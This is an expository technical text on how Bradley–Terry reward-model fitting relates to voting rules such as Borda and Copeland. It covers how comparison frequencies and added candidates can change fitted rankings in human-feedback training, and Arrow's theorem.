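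The limiting scores rank the candidates by a Borda count whenever a developer draws both members of each pair independently from one distribution μ over the candidates, a method called independent candidate sampling. Comparing all pairs equally often is the special case in which μ is uniform.

### The theorem and its proof

The Borda score of a candidate x is its probability of beating an opponent drawn from μ:

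Borda(x) = Σ μ(y) p(x,y).

Here y runs over all candidates, including x itself, and p(x,x) counts as 1/2.

Suppose μ gives every candidate a positive probability, each candidate has its own free score, and a finite fit exists. Then, by the theorem, x has a higher limiting score than y exactly when x has a higher Borda score than y.

The proof starts from the win-balance equation. Under independent sampling, the weight of the pair x and y is proportional to μ(x)μ(y), so the equation for x is

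Σ μ(x)μ(y) σ(s(x) − s(y)) = Σ μ(x)μ(y) p(x,y).

The factor μ(x) appears in every term and cancels. Adding the comparison of x with itself changes nothing, because it contributes the same amount to both sides. What remains is

Σ μ(y) σ(s(x) − s(y)) = Borda(x).

Let f(t) = Σ μ(y) σ(t − s(y)), which is the fitted model's average win probability for a candidate with score t. This function is the same for every candidate, and it is strictly increasing because every sigmoid in the sum is. Since Borda(x) = f(s(x)), the fitted scores and the Borda scores rank the candidates in the same order.

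In population P with equal weights, the Borda scores are (0.5 + 1.15)/3 = 0.55 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.35 for C. The fitted probabilities give the same values because each candidate's expected wins equal its actual wins.

Counting self-comparisons as ties can change the ranking when μ is uneven. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 92% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. Bradley–Terry scores can fit these preferences. If μ gives B a probability of 0.8 and A and C 0.1 each, A wins 59% of its comparisons with other candidates and B wins 68%, because B meets the weak C half the time while A mostly meets B. Raw win rates would therefore rank B first. The Borda scores, which include the ties, are 0.58 for A and 0.54 for B, so they rank A first, as the fit does.

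The theorem also holds for a finite dataset if every pair has the same number of votes and a finite fit exists. The fitted order then ranks items by their number of wins.

### From chess to human feedback

Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Zermelo's chess paper, in a journal volume dated 1929, and then to Bradley and Terry (1952), Ford (1957), Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983). All five papers assume that a Bradley–Terry model generated the win probabilities, in which case the Borda order is the order of the true scores. The proof above does not need that assumption, so the theorem also covers preferences that no scores can fit. Halpern and colleagues credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the statement closest to this general form.

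Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for human feedback without assuming that the model is correct. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a vote but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or criterion. The loss depends only on win probabilities averaged over the hidden context, so the theorem holds whatever that context is. They assume uniformly random pairs, unlimited comparisons and a score for each candidate that can vary independently, and they credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results.

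Siththaranjan and colleagues cover data with no finite fit by adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. In the proof, this adds a multiple of t to f(t). The resulting function is still increasing, so the scores keep the Borda order. If μ is uneven, the penalty on each score must be proportional to μ(x), because otherwise dividing by μ(x) would leave a different function for each candidate.

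### Unanimity, but not majority rule

If every annotator has a consistent ranking and prefers x to y, x gets the higher Borda score. Anyone who prefers y to a third candidate also prefers x to it, so x does at least as well as y against all the others, and x wins every direct comparison with y. This guarantee can fail under other pair distributions or when annotators' preferences are inconsistent. For example, if every annotator prefers x to y, y to both v and z, and both v and z to x, then y gets the higher score because it beats two candidates and x beats only one.

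*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda count respects unanimity but can depart from the majority order even when that order has no cycle. In population P, for example, the Condorcet winner A comes second under Borda.

Even a candidate that most people rank first can lose. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three of five people rank the colours blue, red, green and the other two rank them red, green, blue. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. With more candidates, a colour can lose even when a much larger majority ranks it first. Suppose a share m of voters rank blue first and red second, and everyone else ranks red first and blue last. With n candidates, red wins whenever m is below (n − 1)/n. With ten candidates, red can beat a colour that 89% of voters rank first.

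A Condorcet winner can't come last, however. It beats every opponent more than half the time, so its Borda score is above 1/2, which is the average Borda score weighted by μ. By the same reasoning, a candidate that loses to every opponent more than half the time can't come first.

### Compromise or blandness

B wins in population P because more people find it acceptable. It is first or second for 90% of annotators, while 35% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and note that the rule ranks polarising responses lower.

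Siththaranjan and colleagues show this effect in a synthetic experiment with candidates numbered from 0 to 1. Every annotator values a candidate below 0.8 at its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the annotators value a candidate at twice its number and half at zero. The average value keeps rising with the number, but the Borda score climbs to 0.90 just below 0.8 and then drops to 0.45 at 0.8. The learned scores closely follow the Borda score rather than the average value.

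Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, defends the Borda count by arguing that rankings contain evidence about how strongly people feel. In one example, 55% of voters rank three candidates y, x, z and 45% rank them x, z, y. A majority prefers y to x, but x wins the Borda count. The minority puts z between x and y, which suggests that it feels more strongly about the choice than the majority, which puts x directly below y. Maskin proves that an observer who cannot tell the candidates apart in advance should expect a larger gap in preference between two candidates when a third is ranked between them. He then relaxes Arrow's independence condition just enough to let this evidence count, and shows that only the Borda count satisfies the relaxed condition and several standard axioms. The argument is weaker for chatbot responses, because a developer influences which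 responses are available to be ranked between two others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the Borda order agrees with the order of average values if people's deviations from the average are independent across candidates and follow the same distribution for every candidate. Their synthetic experiment breaks this assumption because opinions differ only about the candidates from 0.8 upwards.

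The usual objection is that the rule rewards blandness. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equal groups who judge summaries:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

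Medium has the lowest average value but the highest Borda score. If each annotator follows Bradley–Terry, medium beats each alternative only 50.3% of the time, and its fitted score is only 0.013 higher than theirs. Medium is also the Condorcet winner, so majority rule would choose it too. The cycle sum is zero, so the scores fit perfectly. The example is therefore an objection to any method that counts votes without measuring strength of preference. The colour example is a better objection to the Borda count in particular, because majority rule would choose blue there.

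*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the training loss may partly explain why some chatbots feel like "the safe average", which people might otherwise attribute to safety tuning. This is plausible, but the theorem can't establish it because deployed reward models can't set each response's score independently.

A Borda count can also give annotators a reason to vote tactically by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In population P, A's supporters could move A to first place by changing only votes between B and C. If about a third of the annotators who prefer A to B and B to C voted for C over B, B's total would fall from 1.30 to 1.14, just below A's 1.15.

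The choice between Borda and majority rule has long been disputed. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* argues for majority rule, in reply to Donald Saari's long defence of Borda.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem gives the order of the fitted scores, but the gaps between them depend on the whole set. In population P, a difference of 0.05 in Borda score between A and B corresponds to a fitted-score gap of 0.22. If a candidate has two equally matched opponents and its win rate against each rises from 95% to 99%, its Borda score rises by less than 0.03, but its lead in fitted score grows by 1.65. The gaps matter when a developer trains a language model on the scores. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, name this as a major difficulty in assessing how well such training serves users on average.

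The theorem also requires that each candidate's score can be set independently of the others. A reward model shares its parameters across responses, so it may be unable to produce the Borda order. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* points out that rewards linear in fixed features cannot always reproduce the Borda count.

Finally, the pair weights must have the product form μ(x)μ(y). Gölz and colleagues note that a general distribution over pairs has no μ, so the Borda score is undefined, and they see no obvious way to extend the theorem. Each candidate's expected wins still equal its actual wins, but candidates face different mixes of opponents. The function f in the proof then differs between candidates, so a candidate with weak opponents can have a high win rate and a low score.

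With three candidates, this problem can't arise as long as every pair has some weight. Setting μ(A) proportional to the square root of w(A,B) w(A,C) / w(B,C), and likewise for B and C, reproduces any three positive weights. Every fit of population P that uses all three pairs is therefore a Borda count against some μ. With four candidates A, B, C and E, the weights must satisfy

w(A,B) w(C,E) = w(A,C) w(B,E) = w(A,E) w(B,C),

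and most sets of weights don't. UltraFeedback's pair weights don't have the product form either, because some pairs have no weight.

### Majority-vote labels and the Copeland rule

Many developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice, according to Halpern and colleagues. This changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland. With enough annotators per pair, the recorded win probability becomes 1 for the majority's choice and 0 for the other candidate. If all pairs have equal weight, a candidate's win total is the number of opponents it beats by majority, which is its Copeland score.

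A Condorcet winner always comes first under this rule, because it beats every opponent and every other candidate loses at least once. The table shows the win totals for population P as the number of annotators per pair grows.

| Annotators per recorded label | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.30 | 0.55 | B |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 0.45 | B |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.31 | 0.42 | B |
| 7 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 0.39 | A |
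| Very many | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |

A developer who raises the number of annotators from five to seven to reduce noise would therefore change which candidate wins.

Majority labels discard the margins, so a 51% win counts as much as a 99% win, and ties between candidates are common. Majority labels also tend to produce infinite scores, because no recorded label goes against a Condorcet winner. In practice, the winner's score then depends on the regularization penalty or on when training stops.

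Two papers make claims that appear to contradict the Borda theorem but are compatible with it if "majority" refers to the recorded labels. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compares reward-model training to finding Copeland winners. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that the fit respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. When each pair has only one label, every recorded win probability is 0 or 1, and the fit ranks candidates by their recorded wins. But one randomly chosen annotator often disagrees with the majority of the population. With a single vote on each pair in population P, B wins both its comparisons 36% of the time and A wins both of its comparisons 33% of the time. As more votes accumulate on each pair, the order settles at B, A,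 C.

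## Changing how often each pair is compared

With equal pair weights, the Bradley–Terry ranking for population P is B, A, C, although a majority prefers A to B. Comparing A with B more often can put A first. The examples below change only the pair weights and keep the win probabilities and candidates fixed. They assume unlimited votes, so there is no sampling error.

### The weight at which A overtakes B

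Suppose that in population P, B–C and A–C each have weight 1 and A–B has weight w. Only the ratios between weights affect the scores, so the weights don't need to sum to 1. By the loop equation, the fit subtracts c/w from A's 0.60 against B, c from B's 0.90 against C, and c from C's 0.45 against A.

When A and B tie, A's fitted probability against B is 0.50, so c/w = 0.10. A and B must also have the same fitted probability against C, so

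0.90 − c = 0.55 + c.

This gives c = 0.175 and w = 0.175/0.10 = 1.75. A comes first only if A–B is compared more than 1.75 times as often as each of the other pairs, which means it makes up more than about 47% of all comparisons.

| Weight of A–B | Share of comparisons | Fitted probability of A over B | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.19 | −1.44 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.45 | −0.22 |
| 1.75 | 47% | 0.50 | 0 |
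| 3 | 60% | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Very large | Nearly 100% | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The same steps work for any three candidates. A scores above B exactly when

w(A,B) × (p(A,B) − 1/2) > (p(B,C) − p(A,C)) / (1/w(B,C) + 1/w(A,C)).

The left side is A's direct advantage over B, and the right side is B's advantage in results against C. The right side shrinks if A or B is rarely compared with C. Therefore, A also comes first in population P if A–B and B–C have weight 1 and A–C has weight below 0.4.

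Population P can also produce a third order, A, C, B, even though 90% of annotators prefer B to C. With the other two weights at 1, this happens when the weight of B–C is below 0.0625, or about 3% of all comparisons. At that threshold B and C tie, which requires c to be 0.40 times the weight of B–C and (0.60 − c) + (0.45 − c) to equal 1, so c = 0.025. No weights can put C above A, because the fitted probability that C beats A is never higher than the observed 0.45.

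The rule also applies to the snack-choice data that Si reanalyses. With equal weights, fruit snacks rank above M&M's, although most people preferred M&M's to fruit snacks, because KitKat beat M&M's by a much wider margin than it beat fruit snacks. M&M's rank second only if the M&M's–fruit snacks pair has more than 1.44 times the weight of each other pair. For Xing's annotator with uneven attention and log-odds of 0.4, 2.0 and 0.4, the truly best candidate ranks first once A–B has more than 1.43 times the weight of each other pair.

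*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) gives a small dataset in which the Bradley–Terry fit contradicts a consistent majority order. Candidate a beats both b and c by 3 votes to 2, and b beats c by 10 votes to 1. The fit puts b's score 0.32 above a's. Weighting the three pairs equally would halve that lead to 0.16, so part of it comes from the larger number of votes on b and c. If a and b had been compared 15 times with the same split, 9 votes to 6, a would lead b by 0.10.

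To see how common such failures are, they drew the three win probabilities uniformly at random from those that favour the order a, b, c. Bradley–Terry broke the majority order in 16.6% of cases. The rule above gives exactly one sixth when all pairs have equal weight. By the same rule, the failure rate rises to 42% if a–b or b–c has a tenth of the weight of each other pair, and falls to 3% if a–c does. Giving too little weight to a pair of neighbours in the order therefore causes far more failures than giving too little to the top and bottom pair.

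### Any order from a majority cycle

In population Q, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Equal weights give three equal scores. Now let the weights be 0.45 on A–B, 0.45 on B–C and 0.10 on C–A. The loop equation becomes

2 logit(2/3 − c/0.45) + logit(2/3 − c/0.10) = 0,

and its solution is c ≈ 0.0342.

| Step | Weight | True probability | Fitted probability | Fitted score gap |
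|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.45 | 0.667 | 0.591 | 0.37 |
| B over C | 0.45 | 0.667 | 0.591 | 0.37 |
| C over A | 0.10 | 0.667 | 0.324 | −0.73 |

A now leads B by 0.37 and C by 0.73. A's actual win total is 0.45 × 0.667 + 0.10 × 0.333 = 0.333, which matches the expected total of 0.45 × 0.591 + 0.10 × 0.676 = 0.333. The fit gives A a 68% chance of beating C, although two thirds of annotators prefer C.

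Changing which pair is compared least often rotates the order. If most comparisons are of a single pair, the ranking is one of the other three orders, depending on which pair it is.

| A–B | B–C | C–A | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | A, B, C |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | B, C, A |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | C, A, B |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | A, C, B |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B, A, C |
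| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | C, B, A |

Whoever chooses how often each pair is compared can therefore get any of the six possible orders from the same annotators. Even nearly equal weights of 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32 produce the order A, B, C, though A's score is only about 0.014 higher than B's.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

Pair weights can also reverse a preference that every annotator shares. Take three equal groups, with these rankings from best to worst:

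- A, B, D, C
- D, C, A, B
- C, A, B, D

Everyone prefers A to B. Two of the three groups prefer B to D, two prefer D to C, and two prefer C to A. Suppose B–D, D–C and C–A each have weight 1, A–B has weight 0.05, and annotators never compare A with D or B with C.

Without any A–B comparisons, the three remaining results form a chain from B to A. Each step has log-odds of log 2, so B would score 3 × 0.693 = 2.08 above A. With a weight of 0.05 on A–B, the chain closes into a loop and the loop equation is

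3 logit(2/3 − c) + logit(1 − c/0.05) = 0.

The solution is c ≈ 0.0412. Each step of the chain now has a fitted probability of 0.6255 and a score gap of 0.513, so B scores 3 × 0.513 ≈ 1.54 above A. The fitted probability that A beats B is 0.18, although the true probability is 1.

A and B tie when the last term of the loop equation is zero, which requires c to be half the A–B weight. The other three terms must then be zero as well, so 2/3 − c = 1/2 and c = 1/6. The tie therefore occurs at an A–B weight of 1/3, or a tenth of all comparisons. The fit ranks A and B in the unanimously preferred order only when the weight is above that.

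When A–B has a weight of 0.05, the full order is B, D, C, A. If annotators compared all six pairs equally often, the win totals would be 2 for A, 5/3 for C, 4/3 for D and 1 for B, which gives the reverse order. The order of A and B can also depend on a pair that contains neither of them. With A–B still at 0.05, lowering the weight of D–C below about 0.058 would put A above B.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove a guarantee about unanimity, but they state it in terms of vote counts. If a beats b more often than b beats a, and a has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other candidate, then a's fitted score is at least as high as b's. If it were lower, swapping the two scores would raise the likelihood. The guarantee does not apply in the example above, because A never meets D and so has no wins against D, while B has many. When everyone prefers a to b, the counts meet the condition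 only if annotators compare the pairs about equally often.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) reaches a matching conclusion for three candidates whose scores can vary freely. If the data contain every comparison, any finite fit respects unanimity. The voters in the paper are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so a violation of unanimity would mean that an answer judged worse on every principle gets the higher reward.

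### Why rarely compared pairs take the error

In a single loop, the error on each pair is c divided by the pair's weight, so a pair with a tenth of another's weight has ten times its error. The fit puts more error on the pair with fewer votes because an error of a given size adds less to the loss there. If a pair's weight drops to zero, the remaining pairs no longer form a loop, and the scores fit them exactly.

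Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if a candidate has met only one opponent, and each has beaten the other at least once, the fitted gap between their scores reproduces the observed win rate exactly. When the compared pairs form no loop, the scores fit every observed win rate exactly, and the gap between any two candidates is the sum of the log-odds along the only chain of comparisons that connects them.

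When there are loops, each fitted gap is a weighted average of such chain sums. For any pair, the error p − q equals m × (ℓ − fitted gap), where m is the sigmoid's average slope between the two values and is always positive. Putting this into the win-balance equation turns it into the weighted least-squares equation, with weights w × m instead of w. The solution follows from a theorem that goes back to Kirchhoff's work on electrical circuits:

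1. List every set of compared pairs that links all the candidates without forming a loop.
2. In each set, add up the log-odds along the chain from A to B.
3. Average these sums, weighting each set by the product of its pairs' weights w × m.

This gives an exact test of whether changing the pair weights can reverse the order of two items, but it is not a shortcut for computing the fitted scores, because the slopes m depend on them. A scores above B under every choice of positive weights if and only if no chain from A to B has a negative sum and at least one has a positive sum. If some chain has a negative sum, putting nearly all the weight on a loop-free set of pairs that contains that chain will place B above A.

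| Pair in population P | Direct log-odds | Sum through the third candidate | Can weights reverse the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.41 | −2.00 | Yes |
| B over C | 2.20 | −0.20 | Yes |
| A over C | 0.20 | 2.60 | No |

Comparing a pair more often never worsens the fit on that pair. If it did, the old scores would have a lower loss than the new ones even under the new weights. Adding comparisons can still hurt the candidate that wins most of them. For example, if the fit gives A a 90% chance of beating B, adding comparisons in which A wins 60% will reduce A's lead. But Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a single extra vote for A can't lower A's score relative to any other candidate, whatever the existing counts are.

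Merging datasets also changes the weights. In another of their examples, a beats c by 6 votes to 4 in each of two datasets. The first dataset also has c beating b by 100 votes to 1, and the second has b beating a by 100 votes to 1. Neither dataset has a loop, so fitting each one separately puts a above c by 0.41. The merged data have a loop, and the fit puts c above a by about 3.9. The fit's error falls mainly on a–c, which has only 20 of the 222 votes.

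The violated condition, which Noothigattu and colleagues call separability, is that if two datasets give the same order for two candidates, the combined data should give that order too. Bradley–Terry can violate separability only when some pairs are compared more often than others. If each dataset compares every pair equally often, the fitted order follows the win totals, which add up when the datasets merge. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the sigmoid with a normal curve, violates separability in about 1.5% of random cases even with three candidates and equal counts.

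Smoothing can change the weights without the analyst noticing. To avoid infinite scores, some analysts add a small fictitious number of wins in each direction to every pair. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, gives an example with four candidates and results on only three pairs:

- Candidate 1 beats candidate 2 by 2 wins to 1.
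- Candidate 1 beats candidate 4 in their only comparison.
- Candidate 4 beats candidate 3 by 2 wins to 1.

Adding 0.1 wins in each direction to all six pairs gives the order 1, 2, 4, 3, while adding 0.5 gives 1, 4, 2, 3. The larger addition puts more weight on invented ties between candidates that never met. Yan proposes adding wins only to pairs that have met. With that change, the order stays at 1, 2, 4, 3 for every amount tried, from 0.001 to 2. The three real pairs form no loop, so scores can fit each smoothed result exactly.

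A very common opponent has a similar effect. Gölz and colleagues construct populations in which almost every comparison of a or b is against a third candidate, c. Suppose 97% of users value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, and the remaining 3% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Each user follows Bradley–Terry with scores equal to five times these values. Users then prefer a to b 71% of the time, and a's average value is 0.19 against 0.03 for b, but b beats c 3.6% of the time and a beats c only 3.2%. In their construction, c appears about e⁵ ≈ 148 times as often as a or b, which puts b slightly above a. By the three-candidate rule, a ranks above b once the a–b pair has more than about 1% of the weight of each other pair.

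In that construction, the two candidates in each pair shown to annotators are still sampled independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that if someone can freely choose how often each pair is compared, the best candidate's average value can exceed that of the candidate the fit favours by any factor. They consider this worrying for Chatbot Arena, which oversampled new and highly ranked models.

### When the order is safe

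If scores can fit the win probabilities exactly, every chain from A to B has the same sum, so no choice of weights can change the order or the gaps. The weights still affect how quickly the estimates converge. Han and colleagues note that existing convergence guarantees can be restrictive when some candidates are compared far more often than others.

Strong stochastic transitivity is a weaker condition that can also keep the order from changing. It requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each with probability at least 1/2, then A beats C with at least the larger of those two probabilities. Fang and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry probabilities always satisfy it. Probabilities that satisfy it need not fit Bradley–Terry, because the condition sets only a lower limit on A's probability of beating C, while Bradley–Terry determines its exact value from the other two.

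Strong stochastic transitivity is equivalent to the candidates having an order in which a higher candidate does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. *To stay discovered* (2018) gives a proof. If A is above B in this order, every term in A's Borda score is at least as large as the corresponding term in B's, whatever the distribution over opponents. Strong stochastic transitivity therefore preserves the order under equal weights, and more generally under any independent sampling of candidates. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) proves the equal-weights case for Elo, a rating system that updates Bradley–Terry scores after each game.

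With three candidates, the protection extends to all positive weights, because any three positive weights have the product form that independent sampling produces. In the two-group mixture, for example, A beats C with probability 0.69, C beats B with probability 0.61 and A beats B with probability 0.84. No scores fit these probabilities, but every choice of positive weights gives the order A, C, B. For three candidates with a strict majority order, the condition is also necessary. If the top candidate's margin over the bottom one is smaller than the larger of the other two margins, some choice of weights will produce a ranking that reverses a majority preference.

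With four candidates, strong stochastic transitivity no longer guarantees that the fit gives the right order under all weights. Suppose the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, B over C and C over D, 0.2 for A over C, and 3 for A over D and B over D. The order A, B, C, D satisfies the condition, since each candidate does at least as well as the next against every opponent. With equal weights, the win totals are 2.03, 1.95, 1.45 and 0.57, so the fit gives the right order.

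Now suppose annotators compare almost only A with C, C with D, and B with D. These pairs form no loop, so the scores follow directly. If D is set to 0, C gets 0.1, A gets 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and B gets 3.

| Pair | True log-odds | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C over D | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B over D | 3 | 3 |
| A over B | 0.1 | −2.7 |
| B over C | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| A over D | 3 | 0.3 |

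B finishes 2.7 above A because B's score comes from an easy win over D, while A's comes from a close contest with C, which barely beats D. A beats D just as easily as B does, but that pair was never compared. Adding a few comparisons of the missing pairs does little to correct this. If A–B, B–C and A–D each have a hundredth of the weight of each of the first three pairs, B still leads by about 2.4. A overtakes B only when each added pair has about three quarters of the weight of each original pair. If only A–B is added, it needs about 5.6 times that original weight, because A's advantage over B is so small.

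Weaker forms of transitivity do not guarantee that the order is preserved, even with equal weights. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) compares the strong condition with two weaker ones. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires only that A's probability of beating C be at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, and weak stochastic transitivity requires only that it be at least 1/2. If A beats B and C with probability 0.60 each and B beats C with probability 0.90, the moderate condition holds, but B's win total of 1.30 exceeds A's 1.20. Population P satisfies only the weak condition.

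Equal weights can still give the right order without strong stochastic transitivity. They do so if, in every pair, the candidate the majority prefers also has the higher win total. Rajkumar and Agarwal, in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014), prove that, with enough votes, the Bradley–Terry fit finds an optimal ranking whenever the preferences meet a "low-noise" condition. Some preferences that no scores can fit also meet this condition. This guarantee depends on the weights. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.60, B beats C with probability 0.65 and A beats C with probability 0.62. Equal weights give the order A, B, C, but B moves ahead of A if A–B has less than 0.15 times the weight of each other pair.

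Game platforms often violate the assumption of equal weights because they match players of similar rating. Tang and colleagues find that matchmaking in real games also changes over time. They warn that under arbitrary matchmaking, Elo can give an inconsistent order even when the players' true strengths are transitive. Early Chatbot Arena also concentrated votes on pairs of models with similar strength, so strong stochastic transitivity alone would not have guaranteed the right order.

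## Adding or removing candidates, and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

A fitted ranking can also change when a candidate joins or leaves, even if annotators compare every pair equally often. In population P, 60% of annotators prefer A to B. When A and B are the only candidates, A leads by log 1.5, or 0.41. Once annotators also compare both with C, B leads by 0.22, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

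Many writers call this a failure of the "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA), but they use the name for several different conditions. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that standard methods go wrong because they assume IIA, while Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that the same methods go wrong because they violate it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain that the two papers mean different things by the term.

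### Three conditions with one name

| Condition | What changes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stability under removal | A candidate joins or leaves | The collective order of the other candidates |
| Arrow's condition | How individuals rank other candidates, while each keeps their own order of A and B | The collective order of A and B |
| Luce's condition | The menu that people choose from | The ratio between the shares of people who choose A and B |

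Stability under removal and Arrow's condition are requirements for a rule that turns individual preferences into a collective ranking, whereas Luce's condition is an assumption about how people choose.

The opening example violates stability under removal. Arrow's condition is violated if all three candidates stay and the 35% of population P who rank them B, C, A switch to B, A, C. These annotators still prefer B to A, so nobody's preference between A and B has changed.

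| | A over B | B over C | A over C | A's win total | B's win total | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.15 | 1.30 | B, by 0.22 |
| After the switch | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.30 | A, by 0.34 |

Only the comparison between A and C has changed, but A now ranks above B. A ties with B once 15% of all annotators have switched, which is less than half of the group.

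Stability under removal is a stronger requirement than Arrow's condition. If removing other candidates never changes the order of A and B, that order must be the one the rule gives when A and B are the only candidates. It can then depend only on how individuals order those two, as Arrow's condition requires. But Arrow's condition does not imply stability under removal. A rule that copies Ann's ranking when there are two candidates and Ben's when there are three satisfies Arrow's condition in both cases, but adding a third candidate can reverse the order of A and B.

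Arrow's framework keeps the set of candidates fixed, so Maskin represents an absent candidate as one that everybody ranks last. In a Borda count, this leaves the other candidates in the same order as removing the absent one would, because each of them gains one point per voter. If everyone in population P ranked C last, A would get 1.6 points per voter and B 1.4, so A would lead, as it does when C is absent.

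### What the model assumes about choices

Luce's condition, from R. Duncan Luce's 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, covers menus of any size. If each candidate has a score and people choose x from a menu with probability

e^s(x) / (sum of e^s(y) over all y on the menu),

then the ratio between the shares of A and B is e^(s(A) − s(B)), whatever else is on the menu. With two candidates on the menu, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

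Luce's condition also forces pairwise choices to fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that people choose from A, B and C in shares a, b and c, all positive. The condition then fixes the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A at a/b, b/c and c/a. These odds multiply to 1, so their logarithms sum to zero around the cycle and scores can fit the choices.

Population P violates Luce's condition. Given all three candidates, 50% choose A, 40% choose B and 10% choose C, so the ratio of A's share to B's is 1.25. Without C, the ratio is 1.5, because all of C's supporters prefer A to B. Luce's condition would require C's supporters to split five to four between A and B.

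The Bradley–Terry model assumes one of the three kinds of independence. If the model described annotators correctly, the fitted ranking would also have the other two, because A's lead over B would equal the log-odds of their direct comparison, and neither a new candidate nor a change in people's opinion of C could alter it. When no scores fit, the lead no longer equals those log-odds. The fit instead matches each candidate's total wins, and results against C count towards the totals of both A and B, so adding C or changing people's opinion of C can change how A and B rank.

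### How often C appears

Adding C is an extreme case of showing it more often. Under independent candidate sampling, the fit ranks candidates by their Borda scores against the sampling distribution μ. A does 0.10 better than B against A itself (0.50 to 0.40, counting a self-comparison as a tie) and also 0.10 better against B (0.60 to 0.50). Against C, A does 0.35 worse (0.55 to 0.90). A's advantage in Borda score is therefore

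0.10 × (1 − μ(C)) − 0.35 × μ(C).

This is positive only when C makes up less than 2/9 of the draws, regardless of how the remaining draws are split between A and B. With equal frequencies, C's share is 1/3, so B leads. If a developer changed the settings of the model that generates responses and C's share fell to 1/5, A would lead.

### A trained model that changes its favourite colour

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether removal has this effect on a trained language model. They simulated five voters, three of whom prefer blue to red. The two-colour version included only blue and red. The three-colour version used the rankings from the earlier colour example, in which three voters rank the colours blue, red, green and two rank them red, green, blue. Adding green does not change any voter's order of blue and red.

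For each version, they generated 2,048 comparisons, each by drawing a pair of colours uniformly at random and then a voter. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, starting from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model without instruction tuning. They then used reinforcement learning against that reward model to train a second copy of Gemma to complete a sentence naming a favourite colour.

The trained model almost always answered blue with two colours and red with three. The loop equation predicts this reversal: blue's score is 0.41 higher than red's with two colours, but adding green puts red 0.31 ahead of blue, mainly because red beats green every time and blue beats green only 60% of the time.

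The experiment used one prompt for each version and perfectly consistent artificial voters, so it doesn't show how often removal matters in practice. It also trained the model with no penalty for moving away from its starting point, so any lead in the scores favours giving the same answer every time. With a penalty, removal would probably only have shifted the proportions of red and blue answers. A comparison method that approximates a maximal lottery (a distribution over answers that no other distribution beats by expected majority margin) produced blue almost every time in both versions.

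### Arrow's theorem

No change of loss function can remove the problem completely. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that certain reasonable demands on a voting rule are incompatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a collective ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Unanimity, also called the weak Pareto condition: if everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
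- No dictator: there is no individual whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how individuals order x and y.

The theorem states that with three or more candidates and finitely many voters, no rule satisfies all four conditions.

If every annotator has a complete and consistent ranking and all pairs have equal weight, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the Borda order. It gives an order for every combination of rankings, provided that a small penalty on large scores handles the cases with no finite fit. It respects unanimity, as Halpern and colleagues point out, and it has no dictator, because every annotator counts equally. It must therefore violate Arrow's independence condition for some combination of rankings, such as population P.

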